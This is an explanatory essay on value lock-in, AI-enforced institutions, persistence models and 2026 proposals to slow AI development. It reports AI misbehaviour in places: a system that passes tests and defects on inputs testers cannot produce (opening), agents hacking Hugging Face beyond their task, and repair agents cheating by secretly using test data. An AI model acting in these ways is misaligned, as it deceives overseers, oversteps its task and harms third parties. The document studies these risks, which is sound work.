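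An AI system might also pass every test and misbehave later. For example, it could wait for an input that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. To catch such a system, the regime would have to supervise it whenever an unfamiliar input appeared, or examine its internal computations for signs of its real goals. Finnveden and his co-authors think a regime that spent heavily on this would more likely than not be able to develop AGI whose workings it understood well. They acknowledge that repeatedly testing and resetting AI systems might be seriously wrong if the systems have morally important experiences.

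Even a perfectly preserved system could inherit bad reasoning from its makers. Suppose a civilisation has committed itself to creating as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems proposes a new kind of digital mind that seems to produce twice as much happiness from the same energy. The argument for it is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw that makes them find it convincing. Fresh copies of the original system would have the same flaw, so they would approve the plan no matter how many were consulted or in what order they heard the arguments.

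A sufficiently cautious regime could respond by banning its AI systems from thinking about ethics or philosophy. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that even incoherent values could remain stable if nobody examined them closely. But many new technologies raise philosophical questions about how to use them, so the regime might have to give up technological progress as well. If it stopped progress before it could settle space, it would die with life on Earth in a billion years or so. Extreme stability may therefore require sacrifices that few founders would knowingly accept.

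A permanent constitution meets the rate definition of lock-in only if conditions worsen under it. But if it forbids people to correct some harm, that harm would outpace correction however slowly it grew. For instance, the founders might include a clause that wrongly denies that digital minds have interests. If the number of such minds later grew, the harm would grow too, and people who recognised the mistake could not amend the clause.

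### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that gradual lock-in would spread the cost and let leaders decide later exactly what to make permanent. Leaders might begin even if they cared only about their own lifetimes, because AI could think much faster than people and so speed up technological change and shifts of power. Without tighter controls, a ruler might face centuries' worth of upheaval within a few decades. Once those controls were in place, extending them might cost little.

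Whether the process succeeds depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines. After *n* periods, the leaders have ruled for 10(2ⁿ − 1) years, so 17 periods last about 1.3 million years. If every period carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power, the chance of surviving all 17 is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 per cent, and it approaches zero as the number of periods grows.

If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance of never losing power is

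0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The leaders have about an 18 per cent chance of losing power in the first 150 years, but only about a 1 per cent chance of losing it at any time after that.

Even the less successful regime, with a constant 10 per cent risk of losing power in each period, becomes far more secure. Each period is twice as long as the last, so the yearly risk falls from about 1 per cent in the first decade to about 1 in 6 million in the seventeenth period. But a regime can rule for ever only if the risk per period falls so quickly that the sum over all future periods is finite. If the risk is 10 per cent divided by the number of the period (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on), it never stops falling, but the sum is infinite and the regime will eventually lose power.

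MacAskill gives no evidence that the risks would fall fast enough, but he thinks it is probably already possible to start such a process. He suggests that the founders of the United States may even have started one. If the United States is the first country to develop superintelligent AI and builds liberal values into institutions that AI enforces, those values could last far beyond the 250 years they have survived so far.

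### MacAskill's other mechanisms and his estimate

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes several other developments that could make values last. One is immortality, through medicine or by copying a mind into software. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People may also be able to design the beings that succeed them, and a dictator whose subjects were all designed to approve of the regime would not need to watch them.

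Designed beings could also fix values in place without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, a generation would stop it by giving all its successors its own moral views. People might also alter their own minds. A religious believer, for example, could make themselves unable to doubt, perhaps under pressure from others to prove their loyalty.

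Other developments would reduce disruption from outside. At technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially every major technology, inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. Defence dominance, when holding territory is much easier than conquering it, could make borders permanent even if no single power ruled. This might happen in space, where the first groups to reach a star system could keep it if it were easy to defend. MacAskill thinks the race to claim star systems could begin soon after AI transforms industry. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light.

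He concludes that lasting effects this century are reasonably likely, and estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will turn out either good or bad, and today the odds are even. The expected variance would fall by a third if events this century were certain to shift the odds to about four to one in either direction. It would also fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance of changing nothing. The estimate is therefore compatible with many partial lock-ins or with a moderate chance of a total one.

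### Thin evidence and doubts about feasibility

Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, called his earlier case for it "pretty hand-wavy" and listed it among the weakest points in his argument about this century. In 2021 he could cite only Riedel's informal notes in support. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided a much more detailed argument, but nobody has tested it, and there is no record of any AI system keeping its goals for even a century.

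Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most causes of change, such as ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge of what its citizens are doing. Technology seems least likely to remove competition between societies, because well-run governments can still attack each other. He suggests that even this competition might end if whoever first developed advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space were too hard to attack.

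On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that long life brings fixed values, even for software. Software can last indefinitely, but its makers often change its values and it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality does not guarantee power either. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly and none has taken over. Of the takeovers MacAskill describes, Hanson thinks permanent values could result only from the one in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he considers this unlikely.

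*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers him. Its argument does not depend on a sudden takeover, because it considers what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create the institution. It also relies on tests and resets to keep values stable, rather than on immortality alone.

The comparison with software is harder to answer. Old programs often stop working even when every digit has been copied perfectly, because the machines and other programs around them have changed. A regime could keep its AI systems useful by updating them, which risks changing their goals, or by preventing the world from changing, which requires far more control. Hanson's objection suggests that the easiest way to build a permanent institution may be to stop progress altogether, though it does not show that permanent institutions are impossible.

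### When outside events cancel an effect

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), offers a way to calculate how much all these doubts matter. He considers an action meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Later events can cancel the effect in two ways. The world may leave the better state, or it may reach that state anyway without the action. If such events occur at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has occurred after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). For a civilisation that stays in the solar system and does not grow, the expected benefit of the action is

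*pv*(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

Here *p* is how much the action raises the chance of reaching the better state, *v* is the extra value that state produces each year, and *T* is how long civilisation could last. If *rT* is large, the benefit is close to *pv*/*r*, so halving *r* doubles it. If civilisation spreads through space, *v* grows over time and a low *r* matters even more.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One reduces the risk that civilisation will end in the next thousand years, and the other pays for public health programmes that produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing the risk does more expected good only if cancelling events are rare enough:

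| Assumptions | Highest rate at which reducing the risk is better | Average time between cancelling events |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation spreads through space | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |
| Civilisation stays in the solar system | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| Civilisation stays in the solar system, with more favourable values of *p* and *v* | 0.006 a year | 170 years |

In the first two rows, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to the long-term option, including a *p* of only 2 in 100 trillion. The last row sets *p* at 1 in 10 billion and assumes that the solar system will support 100 times as much value as it does today. The required rate varies too much for the model to settle whether long-term effects should dominate decisions, but the results show how heavily the answer depends on persistence.

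Tarsney expects *r* to be higher for changes to institutions or values than for human survival, because people can more easily reverse such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. An AI-enforced constitution may be an exception. Its founders would design it to be nearly impossible to reverse, and if rivals were ready to impose permanent constitutions of their own, a failed first attempt might leave no second chance. But if every likely winner would choose much the same constitution, it would matter little who won, however long the result lasted.

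Tarsney also raises the worry that even a civilisation certain to survive might keep moving between good and bad institutions, so that its survival would have almost no expected value. He doubts that the good and bad periods would cancel out so exactly. A permanent constitution would stop this movement, but it might lock in bad institutions.

Uncertainty about *r* favours the long-term option, because most of the expected benefit comes from the cases in which *r* is very low. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that an AI-enforced constitution would be about as durable as Confucian orthodoxy, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending each year, but allows a 1 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100 million. They should expect the constitution to last about a million years on average, and more than 99 per cent of that average comes from the less likely case.

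Sceptics could therefore be right about almost everything, and the expected effect could still be large. Tarsney finds a similar pattern in his own results, and it makes him uneasy because the case for the long-term option may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Philosophers disagree about whether to base decisions on such probabilities. MacAskill's argument depends on them much less, because he thinks lasting effects are reasonably likely, but a reader who accepts Hanson's doubts can't avoid the problem so easily.

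## Proposals to slow AI development so that correction can catch up

Many people who build AI fear that it will improve faster than anyone can make it safe. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It had 1,224 signatures a day later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AI systems above a chosen level of capability appear, in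 one country or worldwide.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies should improve AI more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the attack had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws might be able to take over the entire internet.

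In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. The fifth principle is pacing. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to restrict models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

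The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

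Testing and independent evaluators would increase corrective capacity by helping people notice problems. A waiting period would slow the growth of capability. That growth is not itself a harm, but it could make the next failure more damaging. Anthropic's version of the waiting period might also help correction, because it rules out only capabilities research and would let safety researchers use each new model from the first day. A temporary slowdown would do lasting good only if people used it to improve correction or if, as in the earlier stock-and-flow model, it kept damage below a point of no return until the danger had passed. Amodei also thinks its value depends on how people use the time. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from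 today's models.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Using a computer model of AI development, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the delay affects one training run while other research continues, and Anthropic can still use what its researchers learn. If the delayed model would have made research 6 per cent faster, for example, going without it for 42 days would set progress back by roughly two and a half days.

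Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining a very substantial delay, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the pause could use up much of Anthropic's lead without much affecting when somebody develops a dangerous system. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Independent evaluators inside the company could answer this.

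Waiting periods would have a larger effect because they would apply to each successive AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long such a policy would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay can be longer than the waiting period because each late model also delays its successors. But it is still fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

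*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research to, say, 15 per cent. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and auditors would check the figures.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
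| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
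| 15 per cent limit on computing power (Larsen and Dean) | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

In his figures for the 60–90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the delays fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day commitment to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe course is to stop the car.

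The limit on computing power comes closest to Amodei's goal, and it could also speed up correction. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 per cent. They still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and would use the year to arrange a more durable policy. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) suggests combining the limit with a waiting period, because the limit works immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

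All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't independently confirm one another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predicted, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, correction has more time to catch up, with or without a waiting period.

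### The speed of AI research and the speed of safety research

The data from OpenAI still show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The figures cover only tasks that staff chose to give to agents, so they would understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

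AI can also speed up correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could repair ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and tested ways to retrain the faulty model, and shared the results.

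Each fault had three to five tests with a maximum score of 1. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, if training raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7, it closed half the gap to 1.0. They combined the tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one test unimproved. This made it harder for agents to succeed by improving only the easiest test. They also hid one test for each fault from the agents.

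The agents' top method improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

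Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which they detected cheating, such as secretly using test data. A low rate of cheating is manageable when people have reliable tests, but it would be a greater problem in research where nobody can easily check the answer. The team deliberately avoided that kind of research.

AI has done much worse at judging which safety research is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least this well about once in 25 attempts, so the result is only modest evidence of skill. When Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores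 below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Current AI therefore seems better at repairing faults that people already know how to measure than at deciding what else needs attention. This resembles the difference between measurable and unmeasurable goals in Christiano's scenario.

None of these figures can show whether correction is keeping up, because they have no common unit. OpenAI's percentages are shares of tasks, Chen and colleagues' are shares of a gap in test scores, and the *TASTE* percentages measure agreement with experts. Only OpenAI's figures track progress over several months. The other experiments do not show how quickly new faults appear in the most capable models, or how much harm a repair prevents.

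Slowing the development of capabilities could also slow correction, since the agents that repaired the models were themselves advanced AI. Whether this matters depends on how much of the remaining safety work AI can do. Amodei expects that an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help, and thinks many years of slower development are necessary.

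### The long reflection and the Long Self-Correction

Other proposals would take far longer, because they aim to improve people's judgement as well as the safety of AI. The best known is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill both advocate. In a discussion with the computer engineer Wei Dai under Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord explained that he intended it to take place before anyone built superintelligent AI, and that he thinks MacAskill did too. People could still develop narrower and safer tools, such as programs that check mathematical proofs. They would delay only technologies and choices that might cause an existential catastrophe, until they knew that the risk was low or unavoidable, or knew how to make a safer version.

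Ord would ideally give this process thousands of years. He calculates that civilisation could wait at most millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. A thousand years is about 2,900 times the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day waiting period.

Dai proposes a Long Self-Correction rather than a "long reflection", a phrase he thinks suggests that people merely need more time to think. He believes people are too flawed to build superintelligent AI, oversee it or provide the values it should follow. In his view, they have no workable theory of morality and are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, but overestimate their competence at both. They compete for status and power, often without admitting it, and flattery or plausible arguments can easily mislead them. They also underestimate how deep these problems go, so they settle for partial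 solutions. Dai lists only flaws he expects to remain hard to fix even with help from AI.

If Dai is right, slowing AI down might not let correction catch up, because the people doing the correcting would keep making the same mistakes. His main source of hope is that humanity has somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and to prevent anyone from having the power to end it permanently.

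Ord replied that he agreed with Dai so closely that he did not see their proposals as alternatives. He too relies on the slow, untidy moral progress of the last few thousand years, made through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He would add scientific research into what humanity can achieve and the downsides of each path. He was not fully convinced by Dai's list, and was unsure exactly what it means to say that people are bad at philosophy.

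Ord and Dai disagree more about when humanity would be secure. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first become secure by reducing the immediate risks to its survival, and then begin the long reflection. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only once its self-correction is largely complete, because even after removing every other risk, people might adopt a bad way of reasoning that leads them permanently astray, or become overconfident and stop correcting themselves too early.

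Ord accepted that such traps might exist but defended his order, comparing it to putting out current fires and building good fire defences before sitting down to think. He expects the remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is also less worried about a bad start because he does not want a formal structure for the reflection, which could itself make getting stuck more likely. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether people could recognise a trap from inside it. Dai's list gives reasons to doubt that they could, while Ord can point out that people have recovered from many earlier mistakes without any plan for doing so.

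One commenter argued that better behaviour has come largely from technology and public scrutiny, so more time would not necessarily make people more moral. Another thought Dai had mistaken useful habits for flaws, since status motivates people to work and deference to institutions helps hold society together. This commenter considered people's poor large-scale cooperation the urgent problem, because they would have to cooperate on that scale before they could begin a Long Self-Correction.

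### Regulatory capture and the cost of delay

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. The same suspicion has appeared in China, where the *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt to restrain Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

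Parts of Amodei's plan are hard to reconcile with this charge. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. But large companies may still be able to afford testing and auditing more easily, and good intentions would not prevent weak enforcement. Mowshowitz worries that companies could meet a risk-assessment requirement without becoming safer. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access AI companies promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

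Sacks has also argued against delay, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, 2026). His argument assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) disputes this, estimating that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

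Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. This advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research, though it would shrink if export controls failed. These replies are fairly strong for a slowdown lasting months, but much weaker for one lasting many years. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an agreement with China, and would prefer to pause AI research soon while the United States tries to negotiate that agreement.

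Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, such as the new cures and abundant robotic labour that Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026). They recommend preparing now for a slowdown that may prove necessary, using measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026) objects more strongly, arguing that investment drives much of AI progress and depends on momentum, so a pause could frighten investors away and superintelligence might never arrive. The post describes that outcome as worse than a moderate existential risk.

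That argument applies mainly to a full pause. A waiting period would still let companies sell their newest models, and in Larsen and Dean's example the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The argument applies much more strongly to a reflection lasting thousands of years. Ord can answer that a few thousand years are a tiny part of humanity's possible future, but this would not help people who died of diseases that AI might have cured. How bad the delay is therefore depends on how one weighs their interests against those of future generations.

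### The power to keep options open

A long slowdown needs somebody to enforce it, which again raises Hanson's worry that a central power could lock in its own values. On Overcoming Bias, he also doubts that a long reflection would achieve much, because he does not think expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. He suspects that many people who favour limits on competition really want to protect the values they already hold, though he credits MacAskill with being less certain that current values are best.

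Ord told Dai that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning every new technology until the reflection was over. They would restrict only radical steps such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. The reflection itself may need no formal structure, as Ord hopes. But an authority would still have to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, even though it would have less to control than under a full ban.

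Enforcement would also become harder over time. Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today. If the price of computing kept falling 6- to 300-fold a decade, training it would cost between $37 and about $5 million in thirty years. The authority would then have to watch far more people, or stop computers from improving. It might use AI to watch them, and a government with loyal AI enforcers could be very difficult to remove.

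Dai's condition that nobody should have the power to end moral progress permanently is therefore hard to meet. Dividing authority among several countries would make it harder for any one to entrench itself, but each would need to trust the others not to build superintelligence in secret. Renewal clauses like those MacAskill and Assadi suggest would also help, though a single failure to renew the restrictions could end the slowdown.

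Hanson's objection is weaker against the shorter proposals. A national agency that enforced a 90-day waiting period would have little power over anything else, and a legislature could abolish it. An authority that protected a period of reflection lasting thousands of years would have to last longer than even China's examination system, which survived for about 1,300 years.

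## Whether the two rates can be measured

People who want to slow AI development argue that capability is advancing faster than correction, but they have no common scale for comparing the two. Most of the other cases have the same problem. Climate change is the only case for which scientists regularly publish figures for both worsening and correction, and even there nobody can say how fast adaptation reduces harm.

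### The six cases compared

| Case | What worsened | What corrected it | Whether anyone measured the rates | Whether correction regained the lead | Definitions of lock-in that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian order in late Qing China | Losses of lives, territory, revenue and control | Provincial armies, arsenals, reforms after 1900 | Neither; historians judge from wars, debts and edicts | No; a revolution replaced the dynasty | Constancy, for the orthodoxy until 1905; rate definition, for the decline after about 1895 |
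| Fossil fuels | CO₂ in the air, warming, sea level | Lower emissions, CO₂ removal, adaptation | Worsening, yes; correction, in part | Not yet | Ord's, for lost ice sheets; rate definition, possibly for sea level |
| Chatbots and beliefs | Spread of errors and loss of dissent, in theory | Independent evidence, open disagreement | Neither; researchers measured the variety of topics | Unknown | Constancy, in simulations; none shown in real use |
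| Economy run by AI | Loss of people's power to steer society, in a scenario | Better targets, regulation, human skills | Neither; a few studies measured doctors' skills | Unknown | Uncertainty and basin definitions; rate definition, if harm means lost control |
| Constitution enforced by AI | Any harm that people may not correct | Nothing, unless the founders allow amendments | Neither; it is a thought experiment | No, by design | Almost all; rate definition, only if harm grows |
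| Slowing AI development | Danger from systems that outgrow their safeguards | Testing, safety research, delay | Capability, in part; correction, only in separate tests | Too early to tell | None yet; the aim is to prevent lock-in |

In most of these cases, damage also weakens the means of repairing it. The Qing government lost revenue and the loyalty of its soldiers, and a society that relies on AI may lose the people who could do the work without it. Climate change fits this pattern less well, because warming has so far done more to weaken forests and oceans than to stop governments from cutting emissions.

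The cases differ most in the evidence behind them. Only the decline of the Qing is over, and knowing how it ended makes each earlier failure look more decisive than it may have been. Climate change is still under way, but researchers can measure it. The evidence on chatbots and an AI-run economy comes mainly from models, scenarios and small studies of one effect at a time.

Comparing the two rates adds little in the case of a permanent constitution, which can forbid correction altogether. The comparison is more useful when a society can do something about a problem but perhaps not enough, as with emissions.

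### Units and values

Worsening and correction often have no common unit. For example, OpenAI counts research tasks, while other researchers report scores on safety tests. It is best to choose one harm and measure both rates by it, such as tonnes of CO₂ emitted and removed, or hectares of Māori land lost and returned. If observers can track the total uncorrected harm, they may not need separate rates, because a rising total means that harm is being added faster than it is corrected.

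This reply works for only one harm at a time. If a country gains income while losing control of its institutions, people have to decide how much each is worth before they can add them up, and those with different values will reach different totals. They can still repeat the comparison on each measure and see whether the verdict changes. For the Qing after 1895, the verdict is the same whether they measure territory, revenue or control of the provinces. In Christiano's scenario, incomes rise while human control declines, so the verdict depends on the measure, and better data would not settle which measure to use.

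### Unused capacity and uncertain trends

Corrective capacity is the most a society could do to correct its problems, which is usually more than it does. In 1898 the Qing court cancelled reforms, but a few years later it adopted them and went further. An estimate of its capacity made in 1899 from its record would have been too low.

Emergencies and past efforts give a rough minimum for how fast conditions can be corrected, as long as the institutions behind them still work. For example, fossil emissions fell during the 2020 pandemic, so a fall of that size is possible, although the later rebound suggests that countries could not easily have repeated it every year. Such evidence doesn't give a maximum, and in the earlier model a modest error in the limit *M* was enough to reverse the conclusion.

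Trends can change too. Solar power has grown much faster than people expected in 2015, so a comparison made then would have underestimated the rate of correction. Forecasters can look only a few years ahead and give ranges instead of single figures, but the ranges become very wide when a problem keeps doubling.

Suppose a problem doubles every 4 months and a remedy takes 24 months to arrive. By then the problem will have doubled six times, making it 64 times larger. If the remedy could take 18 to 36 months, the problem could be about 23 to 512 times larger when it arrives. Being unsure of the delay by a factor of 2 makes the size of the problem uncertain by a factor of more than 20. The table adds uncertainty about the doubling time.

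| Time until the remedy arrives | Growth if the problem doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 64 times | 23 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 16 times |
| 36 months | 4,096 times | 512 times | 64 times |

A planner could not use these figures to decide how large a remedy to prepare. But a remedy designed for the problem's present size would be much too small in every cell of the table, so some conclusions hold even if the errors are very large.

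A problem's growth during the delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 8 therefore helps as much as cutting the delay from 24 months to 12, since either change reduces the growth from 64 times to 8. This is the strongest argument for slowing AI development, if its dangers grow by doubling. But no problem doubles forever, so a forecast also has to include when the doubling will stop.

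### Distorted figures and hindsight

A process may distort the measurements used to judge it, as New York's police distorted their crime figures. People can address this by collecting evidence that the process cannot influence. Interviews with officers exposed the false crime figures, and Chen and colleagues hid one test for each fault from the AI agents that were trying to repair it. Collecting such evidence becomes harder as people hand more of the checking to AI systems. If those systems also conduct the interviews and write the hidden tests, there may be no outside check left.

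Historical cases pose a different problem, because writers usually choose them after learning how they ended. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) demonstrates this bias with simulations. Some stable systems collapse by chance, and researchers who examine only those will sometimes find the same statistical patterns as in systems approaching a tipping point. Someone who studies only fallen dynasties may likewise find a long decline before each fall.

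Historians can reduce the bias by choosing cases according to the pressure each society faced, whether or not it survived. This is why Japan should be studied alongside China. But two countries make a small sample, and neither shows what would have happened in China if the court had reformed earlier. Any claim that a society is stuck on a bad path requires an estimate of how it would have fared on another. Economists have argued for decades about this problem in a much simpler case.

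### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. In the early 1870s the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his typewriter so that its metal printing arms would jam less often. Other machines soon avoided the problem, and some of them had an "Ideal" keyboard, with a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, so QWERTY's early lead was small.

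David attributed QWERTY's victory to three conditions that arose with touch typing in the late 1880s. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match. Each keyboard became more useful as more people adopted it, because typists learned the layout that offices owned and offices bought the one that typists knew. Finally, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could cheaply change their machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. David cautioned that one story could not show how much of the economy works this way.

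*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) put the argument in mathematical form. *Path Dependence* (Puffert) reproduces an example in which technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10, rising by 1 with every ten earlier users. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. B would be better for everyone once it had more than 30 users, but each newcomer compares present payoffs and chooses A, so nobody adopts B.

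Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on a US Navy study in which typists who switched to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy, as they describe in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The study had calculated improvement differently for its two groups of typists, in a way that favoured Dvorak's layout, and by one account Dvorak had run it himself.

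They put more trust in a later test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists practised on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

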